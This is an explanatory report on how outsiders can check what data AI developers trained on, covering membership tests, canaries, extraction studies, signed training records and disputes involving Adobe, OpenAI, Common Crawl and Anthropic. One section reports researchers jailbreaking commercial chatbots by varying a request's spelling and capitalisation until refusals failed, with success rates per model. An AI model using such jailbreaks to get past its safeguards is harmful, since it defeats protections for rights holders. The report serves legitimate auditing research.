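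Another approach is dataset inference, which pools weak evidence from many documents and compares them with similar documents that the owner never released. According to *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), the two sets must come from the same source, and the unreleased set must stay private. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes how a mismatch between the sets can make the method wrongly indicate that a developer used the data. It also reports that researchers have built versions for image generators.

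Zhang and colleagues object that publication can spoil the comparison. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that was never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia. An author who compared the model's predictions for the published text and the Leo Osborne version would wrongly conclude that the developer had used the books. The objection is strongest for famous works. Publishing an ordinary company manual would affect other pages much less, because few people would write about it.

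A disgruntled author could also cause a false alarm on purpose, by putting specially written text online so that a test flags a work the developer never used (*What Really is a Member?*, 2025). Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data, and that a company under investigation could discredit the investigator by demonstrating this. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), a legal article, recommends that courts treat the tests as supporting evidence and also examine the developer's logs and data records.

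### Planting a random string

An owner who prepares before publishing can avoid the problem of the unknown false-alarm rate. Suppose a news site generates 1,000 random strings of letters and numbers, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of its pages, where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. When a new model comes out, the site measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the hidden string ranks in the top ten, which would happen by chance 1% of the time, the site has evidence that its pages were in the training data.

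A model that was never trained on the hidden string may still predict some strings better than others. But only ten can rank in the top ten, and the lottery was equally likely to pick any of the 1,000. The chance of a false accusation is therefore at most 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent, whatever else the developer did. In general, if the owner picks one string at random from N and accuses the developer only when that string ranks in the top k, the chance of a false accusation is at most k/N.

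Zhang and colleagues call such a string a canary. The lottery must be random, and the string must be so meaningless that nobody repeats it or writes about it, which avoids the Harry Potter problem. The site would also be wise to deposit the list and its choice with a third party beforehand, so nobody can accuse it of choosing the string after seeing the results.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, and detection is harder. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted made-up sequences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could detect long sequences repeated many times, with an AUC of 0.75, but developers routinely remove repeated passages from training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of each trap to get around this, but acknowledges that a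 determined developer could still remove them.

Other researchers mark the whole text instead of hiding a string in it. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, make small edits so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, then look for the same pairs in what the model writes. They could detect the mark even when marked text made up less than 5 percent of the data. Their results concern fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a much smaller collection. It would be far harder to detect the mark from a few articles among trillions of words from the web.

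Canaries and watermarks cannot help with work that is already online without them. A canary also doesn't show how a page got into the data, though an owner who sells licences could learn more by putting one random string in the copies it sells and another on its public site. If a model recognised only the public string, the developer's licence would not explain where the developer got the text.

### When a model recites a book

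The most persuasive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces by itself. Researchers call this extraction. A judge or a customer can read a reproduced page of a novel and compare it with the original, which they can't do with a high score in a membership test.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). They counted the passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would still produce the whole passage only about 0.5 percent of the time.

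They also checked for false alarms by running the test on novels published after the models' training had ended, and it found only copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, which Microsoft trained without whole copyrighted books, had memorized only widely repeated passages, such as verses from the King James Bible. A short quotation can therefore come from almost anywhere, but a long passage that isn't widely quoted is hard to explain unless the text was in the training data.

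The researchers found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. At a threshold of 1 percent, they could recover 91 percent of the Harry Potter book in pieces, but only 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta. The Harry Potter book and *Sandman Slim* were both in Books3, a pirated collection that the researchers report Meta used to train the model. Someone relying on extraction would have detected Meta's use of Rowling's book but wrongly concluded that it had not used Kadrey's.

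Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they refuse some requests and filter some answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. When a chatbot refused, they used a jailbreak (a way to get past refusals), varying the spelling and capital letters of the request until one version worked. The table gives their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

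| Model, as tested in 2025 | Versions of the request tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank how much each one memorised. Most attempts on other copyrighted books recovered 10 percent or less.

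Careless extraction tests can mislead. In 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any run of five words that a model's output shares with the book. The model also had 100 tries at each excerpt, with a detailed summary of it in the prompt, so it produced about 100 times as much text as the book contains. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not report how a book the model had never seen would score under the same method. Cooper accepts that some of its other results are genuine, including passages hundreds of words long. Cooper co-wrote the two extraction studies described above, so this is a dispute between rival methods, but the objection to five-word matches is sound. It also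 matters for copyright suits, because people involved in them, or planning them, had asked Cooper about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

How strongly a recited book counts against a developer depends on what the developer promised. If a company says it used only public-domain and openly licensed work, and its model recites most of a recent novel, the claim is almost certainly false. If the company says everything is licensed, someone would have to check whether it had a licence for that novel. The recitation would be only weak evidence against the promise "We do not scrape", because that promise covers only the company's own conduct.

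### Why passing a test proves little

A model may recite almost nothing from a book it was trained on, as with *Sandman Slim*. A test can also detect a training document that is hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the documents that their test had correctly identified as training data, and even the easiest would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success.

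A developer that wants to hide its sources can also have another model paraphrase the works before training. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) found that this weakens the tests. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026), the tester also rewrites the works, using the model's responses as a guide, and tests the new versions. This improved detection, but a tester who finds nothing still can't tell a model trained on clean data from one trained on well-disguised copies. Synthetic data poses the same difficulty even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

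### Testing through a chat window

Most membership tests need the probability that the model gave to each word, but a chat window shows only the words. The main obstacle is access, and developers decide how much outsiders get. Training a model to be a chatbot is a smaller obstacle. When Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full process, 89 percent of the average effect of training on a document remained.

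Someone with only a chat window can attempt extraction, as Ahmed and colleagues did, or look for a watermark in the model's writing. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a two-part mark made of invisible characters. The tester sends the first part to the model and checks whether the second comes back. The owner chooses the mark at random from a set, so the k/N limit on false alarms applies too. This method is also for fine-tuned models.

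The tester also has to make sure that the chatbot isn't simply quoting a page it has just fetched from the web.

### Spot checks by a certifier

A certifier such as Fairly Trained could do more than an outsider because it can refuse a label to a developer that withholds access. It could ask for word probabilities and a copy of the model from an earlier stage of training. It could also work with rights holders to plant canaries in works that the developer promises not to use. *Perturb Your Data* (2025) similarly suggests that either the creator or an authorised intermediary could test for its watermark. The certifier would have to keep the canaries secret, and it could check only models trained after it had planted them.

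The invented test of 1,000 books becomes more useful if each contains its own random string, because the lottery then guarantees the 1 percent false-alarm rate. If the certifier refuses the label when the test flags 20 or more strings, it would wrongly refuse an honest developer only about 3 times in 1,000. If the detection rate is still 5 percent, a developer that used all 1,000 books would almost certainly fail. One that used 100 of them would get about 14 flags on average and fail only about 7 percent of the time. In the earlier invented example, cheating stopped being worthwhile only when the chance of exposure passed 25 percent, so this check would deter that developer from taking the whole collection but not from taking a tenth of it.

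## Tamper-evident records of the training run

Statistical tests on a finished model do badly because one document leaves so little trace in it. A developer could avoid this problem by recording its data during training in a form it can't later alter without detection. The easiest of these records to produce are little more than signed statements, while the most rigorous can take a thousand times as long to produce as the training they describe.

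### Fingerprints, commitments and proofs

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Anyone who has the file can therefore check it against the hash, while someone who has only the hash can't reconstruct the file from it.

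A developer can commit to its training data by publishing a hash of the data before training. If it swaps the data afterwards, the hash will no longer match. For a large collection, it can hash each document, then hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat the pairing until one hash is left, which it publishes. A million documents need 20 rounds of pairing, so the developer can prove that an article is in the collection by showing the article and 20 hashes, without revealing any other document.

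The commitment fixes what is in the collection, but the developer must also prove that it trained the model on that collection and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any method of proving this a "Proof-of-Training-Data".

Developers want to prove what data they trained on without showing it, and a zero-knowledge proof makes that possible in principle. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that a red ball and a green ball differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks which happened. Someone who sees colour always knows, while someone bluffing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 answers right. The friend never learns which ball is red. Proofs about computer programs also rely on random challenges that a cheat can't keep answering correctly. *Founding Zero-Knowledge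 Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about either.

### Signed lists of ingredients

Some software companies publish a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Researchers have extended the idea to AI models, listing datasets, code, settings and weights, with a hash of each. The issuer digitally signs the list to create a tamper-evident record, called an attestation, of what went into a training run. Many of these projects use in-toto, a framework for signing a record of each step in building software.

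Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a demonstration called *AIBoMGen*, in which a neutral platform trains the model. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings but can't run its own code. The platform hashes every file and signs the list, so the developer can't declare one dataset and train on another. Producing the list took about 0.4 seconds whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The platform handles only simple models that sort or score tables and images, and the tests ran on a single computer.

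Such a list can also record licences and consent. The signature proves that nobody has changed those entries since signing, but the platform can't tell whether they were true when signed. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform doesn't check a dataset's quality or the intent behind it. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) propose a similar record that gives each dataset's licence, source address and access time. They warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

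Customers could refuse models that come without such records. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) suggest an automatic gate that checks a model's signed claims and admits it, blocks it or holds it for human review. They have not yet tested the gate, and it would depend on developers issuing the records. A signed licence entry is better than a line in a blog post because the developer can't later deny having made it. But its accuracy still depends on the developer's honesty, as with Fairly Trained's certificates.

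### Checking saved checkpoints

Developers routinely save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A checker who has the checkpoints, the data and the order in which the data was used can repeat the training between two checkpoints and see whether the result matches the second. Choi and colleagues looked for checks that need less computation. One relies on the fact that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If the developer says it used certain documents shortly before a checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict them unusually well. The developer also has to fix the random seed in advance. This number determines "random" choices such as the order of documents, and fixing it prevents the developer from trying many seeds and picking a convenient one.

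Their checks caught many kinds of cheating, but the check for recent text has a serious gap. A developer that used all its declared data plus some pirated books would pass, since the declared documents would leave the expected traces. When Liu and Sharma (2026) tried the method in *Training Witnesses*, it couldn't reliably detect added data, the kind of cheating that matters most for an exclusion claim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the protocol also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because that data doesn't exist before training begins.

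### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof would catch added data, since the proved calculation uses only the committed data, but producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews proofs for a kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, 1,000 steps would take 50 hours to prove. Much of the work is accounting for every intermediate number in the calculation.

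Proving a full training run is harder still. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network, so 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. They consider the computation needed to prove the full training of a large language model prohibitive, so their method proves something narrower. The developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the calculations their prototype covers took 131 seconds to prove for one passage.

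Liang and colleagues' method could help with tests that look for traces of training data, though it doesn't itself show what the model was trained on. For example, the news site that planted a random string could ask the developer to prove the model's predictions for all 1,000 strings in its lottery. Proving them one at a time would take about a day and a half, and the developer would not have to hand over the model.

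*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a proof of where training data came from. The developer commits to a list of its data sources and their licences, then proves that it produced the new model from a public starting model using that data. Each step takes 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and a customer can check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. But the proof doesn't cover how the starting model was trained. If that model was trained on Common Crawl, the customer has strong evidence only about the fine-tuning, which is a small part of the training.

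Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) think the high cost is avoidable because it comes from current methods. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, they describe a design in which the developer commits to its dataset, starting weights and procedure, then publishes hashes of intermediate results throughout the run. An auditor installs devices that record the traffic between machines, and picks steps at random for the developer to prove. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of a training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget.

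Nobody has built this kind of system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working proof of concept to take about three years. They list thirteen unsolved problems. They think the riskiest is proving that the training run calculated its weight adjustments correctly, even for a model with only a million weights. The first version would leave out reinforcement learning and "mixture-of-experts" models, which many developers now build and which use only some of their weights for each word.

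### Trusting the chip

Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or change. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, which lets an outsider confirm which program is running. A training program in a sealed area could hash every file it used, and the outsider would have reason to trust the resulting list of hashes. This takes much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does the usual training calculations at close to their usual speed.

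The hardware has only recently begun to suit large training runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full-scale training inside the sealed area of a general-purpose processor is often impractical, and instead uses that area to spot-check the work of a fast, unsealed graphics chip. Nvidia has also added sealed modes to its graphics chips. On the H100, the mode does not protect the memory or the direct links between chips, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The newer Blackwell chips encrypt those links, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Encrypted links matter because the largest models train on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

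The outsider has to trust the manufacturer and hope its design has no flaws. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention that researchers have broken into earlier sealed areas through side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing. A developer that wanted to cheat would also have the machines in its own building.

Sealed hardware could supply evidence that a hash can't. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted program can prove it fetched a page from a particular website, but not that the information on the page is correct. For training data, where a page came from may matter more than whether it is correct. A developer could prove that it collected an article through a publisher's paid feed rather than from a pirate site with the same text. The proof wouldn't show that the publisher had the author's agreement.

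### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma wanted machine-learning researchers to be able to check one another's results without repeating expensive training. They were most concerned about laboratories cheating by training a model on the questions they would later use to evaluate it. A developer that secretly trains on pirated novels is also concealing its training data, so the system Liu and Sharma published in September 2026 applies to sourcing claims as well.

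It follows the training one update at a time. In each update, the program reads a batch of text and adjusts the weights.

1. Before the run, the system records the starting weights and the program that carries out an update. It measures the program's size, because a program with a library of books inside it could train on them without declaring any data.
2. At each update, it records hashes of the batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after.
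3. It signs the record with a key that it uses only once, and includes a hash of the previous record. Anyone who removes or edits a record breaks the chain from that point on.
4. A random number calculated from the record then decides whether to replay the update. Liu and Sharma replayed about 1 in 100. The developer can't tell beforehand which ones the system will choose.
5. In a replay, the system repeats the update with the declared data and checks that the result matches the record.

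Saving all the weights at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies them by a fixed set of random numbers to get a much smaller table, and hashes that. Someone could try to alter the weights without changing the small table, but they would have to alter many weights at once, which makes the change easier to catch when a replay compares one weight chosen at random. Anyone who has the finished model can compute the same hash and confirm that it belongs to the chain.

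A newspaper could use the chain to look for its own articles. Besides hashing each whole batch, the system hashes every run of consecutive tokens of a set length. If the length were 50, an article of 1,000 tokens would contain 951 such runs. The newspaper hashes its article the same way and searches for matches. A match means the developer trained on that passage. If there is no match anywhere in an unbroken chain, the developer did not train on the article word for word. On their public website, Liu and Sharma store the hashes in a compact table, so a search occasionally returns a false match but never misses a real one.

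In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the system caught swapped, added and removed text almost every time with 1 percent of updates replayed, once there was enough of it to meaningfully affect a model's behaviour. Training the largest model, which was split across two chips, took up to 19 percent longer and used up to 11 percent more memory. The two-chip setup reduces the slowdown, because the system can do some of its copying while the chips wait for each other.

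What outsiders can check depends on what the developer releases.

| The developer releases | Can outsiders check the declared training data? | Can outsiders check that it left out a given text? |
|---|---|---|
| Data, method and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights only | No | Yes |
| Only a chat window or paid access | No | No |

The middle row is the most useful to creators. A company could keep its data private, publish its weights and still let a novelist confirm that it had not used the exact text of her book. But the leading chatbots belong in the last row, because outsiders can't compare a model they don't have with the chain. A certifier could examine the weights in confidence, but customers would then have to trust that the chatbot runs on the certified model. Proofs of that are getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a vendor, Attestable, that reports proving the output of Google's Gemma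 4 31B at 53 tokens per second.

The system makes the ordinary assumption that nobody can break standard hashes and signatures. More questionably, it also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma protect this program by scrambling its code. They gave an AI agent eight hours to forge a record and it failed, but they did not carry out a full professional security audit. Their mathematical proofs assume a stronger method of protection than the one they use, which they chose because it is faster.

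The checker must also have the starting weights and count every attempt. Otherwise a developer could keep restarting a dishonest run until the replays happened to miss all the cheating.

### How much could slip through

If a replay always exposes a dishonest update, each one has a 99 percent chance of escaping detection, so the chance that 500 undeclared updates all escape is 0.99 to the power 500, or about 0.7 percent. The table also shows roughly how much text is involved, assuming a million tokens per update and 130,000 tokens per novel.

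| Undeclared updates | Novels they could hold | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 99% |
| 29 | 220 | 75% |
| 100 | 770 | 37% |
| 500 | 3,800 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 7,700 | 0.004% |

A developer that secretly trained on a large pirate library would almost certainly be caught. In the earlier invented example, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure passed 25 percent, and 29 undeclared updates are enough to pass that level. A single novelist gets much less protection, because a developer could fit her book into one update and escape 99 times in 100. To have an even chance of catching that update, the system would have to replay half the run. Spreading the book over many updates would not help the developer, because more updates would then contain undeclared text.

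The sum is too simple in one respect, because a developer could adjust the weights directly so that the fingerprint doesn't change. If a developer just trains on extra text, a replay will end up with different numbers and expose it. After a direct adjustment, though, the replay may have to rely on its single randomly chosen weight, and the guarantee that Liu and Sharma can prove is far weaker. They tried this type of attack on a finished model with 100 million parameters, and couldn't change its behaviour much without the change showing in the fingerprint. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that no such attack could work.

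### What a perfect record would leave open

Even a complete record would not show whether the data was licensed. A bought novel and a pirated copy of it contain the same words, and files with identical text have the same hash. Judge Alsup could not have used a record of the text in Anthropic's training run to determine which books the company had bought and which it had pirated.

Rewording defeats the search for exact passages. If the system hashes runs of 50 tokens, changing one word in every 40 leaves nothing to match. Matches can also be lost by accident, because a scanned book may contain misread letters and a republished article may have new punctuation. A newspaper that finds no match has good evidence that the training data didn't include its exact text, but weaker evidence that the data didn't include its reporting in other words.

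If a developer trained on synthetic data, the record would show that a model wrote the text, but tracing the data further would require a record for that model and for any model that supplied its training data. A record of the CommonCanvas run, for example, would not show what data its caption-writing model was trained on. The same problem arises when a developer starts from another model's weights. Liu and Sharma's system covers fine-tuning, but not the original model's training.

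The chain has to be running when training begins, so developers cannot produce such a record for any model already on sale.

### Joining the record to licences

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying that licensed data was used correctly as an unsolved problem, and suggests that it may need legal as well as technical work. A plausible solution would combine a tamper-evident training record with a public register of licences. Rights holders would register the hash of each work, state whether the licence permits training and for how long, and sign the entry. A checker would then look up each hash from the training record in the register.

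Suppose a developer trained on 10 million documents. The register shows valid training licences for 7 million, and another 2 million match a list of public-domain works. The developer would have to explain the remaining million, which may be its own material, licensed works whose punctuation differs slightly from the registered copy, or scraped pages. The checker could back-check a random sample of the 7 million with the rights holders, as in the scheme modelled on Gujarat. Unlike in that scheme, the developer could not hide works by leaving them off its list.

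Parts of this already exist. Akgül and colleagues' system has the developer commit to licences, among other things, and can also enforce limits on how much a model learns from each source. In *ZKPROV* (2025), whoever controls a dataset signs a description of it, and the developer proves that its model came from an authorised dataset without showing the data. It was designed with health records in mind, where the signer might be a hospital. Liu and Sharma's website looks up the hashes from a training run in a store of known text collections, and displays the name of each collection it recognises with the share of text it identified. Adding each collection's licence would be fairly easy.

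A proof based on the register would pass even if the register's entries were wrong, and wrong licence labels are common. A record label could also register a singer's songs without asking her. Published hashes can reveal more than developers would like. A rival with its own copy of Common Crawl could hash every page, compare the results with the published chain and learn which pages the developer had kept. A zero-knowledge proof that every document is in the register would avoid this, but it would take more computation.

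No developer appears to have linked a proof of training to a register of licences, and none of the leading companies appears to have published a proof of training for a commercial model. Publishing one would be risky, because it would give anyone who wanted to sue the kind of evidence that Like Company lacked. By Grossman's reasoning, buyers should be suspicious of a developer that refuses to keep such a record, but only once keeping one is easy. The practical tools are only a few months old and have not yet been tested on models hundreds of times larger than Liu and Sharma's.

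## Promises compared with court records, leaks and investigations

No leading developer has published a training record of that kind, so outsiders mostly learn what went into a model when a reporter or a court obtains a company's own files. The strongest evidence is a judge's finding or a company's confirmation of a report. A complaint in a lawsuit is weaker because it contains only allegations, which the company may later disprove.

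### AI-made pictures in Adobe Firefly

Adobe released a test version of its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023. Adobe's general counsel, Dana Rao, wrote that the company had trained it on Adobe Stock pictures, licensed content and public-domain works. Adobe called it a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which was trained on pictures scraped from the web.

In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on pictures made with rivals' generators. Adobe said about 5 percent of the training images were AI-made. Its stock library had accepted such pictures since late 2022, according to The Star's *Adobe’s ‘ethical’ Firefly AI was trained on Midjourney images* (2024), which reprints Bloomberg's story. Contributors had to label them as AI-made but did not have to name the tool. By the time of the report, about 57 million pictures, or 14 percent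 of the library, carried the label. One contributor, Brian Penny, had uploaded thousands, mostly made with Midjourney, and was surprised when Adobe paid him a bonus for helping to train Firefly.

Much of the evidence was in two chat groups that Adobe ran on Discord. In June 2023 an Adobe employee wrote there that the finished version of Firefly would leave AI-made content out of its training data. In September, when Adobe released that version, a colleague wrote that the company had decided to include such content because it "enhances our dataset training model". Adobe had told some of its suppliers about the change without making it clear to customers. Anonymous employees told Bloomberg that staff had disagreed about the practice since Firefly's early days.

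Adobe did not dispute the facts. A spokesperson replied that every picture submitted to the library is checked for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. Adobe's response is an admission about the data, but not an admission that it misled anyone.

Rao's description may be literally true, because contributors license what they upload to Adobe Stock. But a customer who chose Firefly because Midjourney had scraped artists' work would hardly have expected Midjourney's output in the training data. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor who studies copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that the AI-made pictures probably did not make Firefly less safe commercially, but undermined the idea that it was different from its competitors.

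### A language model outside the Firefly pledge

Adobe also says that it does "not mine content from the web to train Adobe Firefly", as quoted in SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026). This is among the most explicit no-scraping pledges from a large developer, but it covers only one family of products. Read literally, the pledge is consistent with the Bloomberg report, because Midjourney did the scraping. Nobody outside Adobe appears to have inspected Firefly's training data to check the pledge.

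The pledge does not cover SlimLM, Adobe's set of small language models for handling documents on phones. In a late 2024 paper, Adobe's own researchers named SlimPajama, a public collection of 627 billion tokens, as a source for SlimLM. SlimPajama is a cleaned copy of RedPajama, a collection that included the pirated books of Books3. The site hosting Books3 had marked it as defunct in October 2023 because of reported copyright infringement.

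Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides for authors, sued Adobe in December 2025, according to eWeek's *Adobe Faces First Major AI Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Arthur Kleiner filed a similar suit two months later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books* (2026). In May 2026, *Tanzer v Adobe Inc Complaint* (2026) also accused Adobe and Nvidia of taking books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. It argues partly that both companies must have used pirated books because no public information shows that either licensed millions of them. By Grossman's reasoning, a reader may be suspicious of the companies' silence, but that silence can't show where a particular book came from.

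The claim that Adobe used SlimPajama is much stronger, because Adobe published that fact itself. It is still only an allegation that this use broke the law. Adobe has filed its answer to Lyon's suit, and *Lyon v. Adobe*, a post on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, describes the answer as having "no surprises".

The pension fund, an Adobe shareholder, argues that SlimLM makes the company's statements about Firefly inaccurate. That argument is weak, since the pledge names only Firefly. Adobe's code of conduct, which the fund also cites, is a better comparison because it applies to the whole company. Under the code, employees must confirm that Adobe has the rights before they copy articles, books or databases. The fund's complaint needs careful reading, though, because its lawyers write that Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement ended a suit by music publishers, when it ended one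 by authors.

### OpenAI's Media Manager

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced a tool called Media Manager. Creators would tell the company which works they owned and whether it could train on them, and software would then find those works wherever they appeared. OpenAI conceded in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that robots.txt was an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the sites that carry their work, and said its goal was "to have the tool in place by 2025". Four weeks later it told the US Copyright Office it planned to launch the tool in early 2025, according to its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024).

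Some creators objected immediately. One musician complained that the offer ignored the work OpenAI had already scraped (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*). The tool had not been released by 2 January 2025 (BGR, 2025).

Anyone could see that the tool was missing, without a leak. It is harder to call the announcement false, because OpenAI had written of a goal and a plan, and outsiders can't tell whether it expected to meet the date. The harm to creators is easier to judge, since the shared refusal signal that OpenAI backed in October 2026 still relies on robots.txt.

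The two documents also differ on a smaller promise, about paywalls. In the May announcement, OpenAI said it excluded *sources* it knew to have paywalls. In the letter to the Copyright Office, it said it avoided *crawling* such sites. Only the first wording would cover a subscription article that OpenAI obtained through someone else's collection.

### What Common Crawl told publishers

Common Crawl's promises affect many developers' data. In its suit against OpenAI, The New York Times put Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training mix at 60 percent. The nonprofit says it removes pages on request and that its crawler obeys robots.txt and does not go behind paywalls.

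In The Atlantic on 4 November 2025, Alex Reisner compared these statements with Common Crawl's archive. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, he found millions of articles there from newspapers and magazines that normally charge readers. Many of these publications' sites send the whole article to the reader's browser, then run a script that hides it from anyone without a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs the script, so it saves the full text.

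Reisner also searched Common Crawl's archive for articles that publishers believed had been removed. The Times had asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a removal request in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that "approximately 50% of this content has been removed". Other publishers received messages that put removal at 50, then 70, then 80 percent. Reisner found large quantities of the articles still in the archive, and he found no sign in the file records that anyone had changed a content file since 2016.

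The search page on Common Crawl's website was the only easy way for publishers to check whether its crawls contained their pages. For more than 1,000 sites, it returned "no captures" for crawls that did contain them. At least one publisher relied on the search page and concluded that its articles were gone.

Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying to publishers or collecting paywalled material, saying that the crawler doesn't log in or evade restrictions. He wrote that nobody can edit the archive's files after publication without breaking them. Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools.

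That reply confirms most of what Reisner found about removal. A developer that downloads the old files still gets the articles, whatever the search page shows. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the lawyer's email, which a publisher would naturally take to mean that half of its articles had been deleted. Whether Common Crawl intended to mislead anyone is still in dispute, and the files can't settle that. But because the archive is public, anyone with enough technical skill can repeat Reisner's search.

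Publishers have since increased the pressure. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, wrote to Common Crawl asking it to honour removal requests from 20 publishers. In June another trade group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the group's lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements amounted to "fraudulent or negligent misrepresentations". Such a claim would depend on what Common Crawl told publishers, so fair use would not be an obvious defence. Common Crawl's director declined to comment on the letter.

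### Pirated libraries at Anthropic and Meta

In an American civil suit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath during a stage called discovery. Authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta show how much discovery can reveal. Neither company had promised to train only on licensed books, so these cases don't expose a broken promise of that kind.

Authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Ten months later, Judge Alsup described in the *Order on Fair Use* how the company had collected its books. In early 2021 a co-founder, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books, according to the passages in infoDOCKET's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025). In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate site. In July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another pirate site,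 the Pirate Library Mirror. Alsup found that Mann and the company knew the books were pirated.

Anthropic later bought printed books and scanned them into the same permanent library, which was meant to hold "all the books in the world" (ruling quoted in Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs*, 2025).

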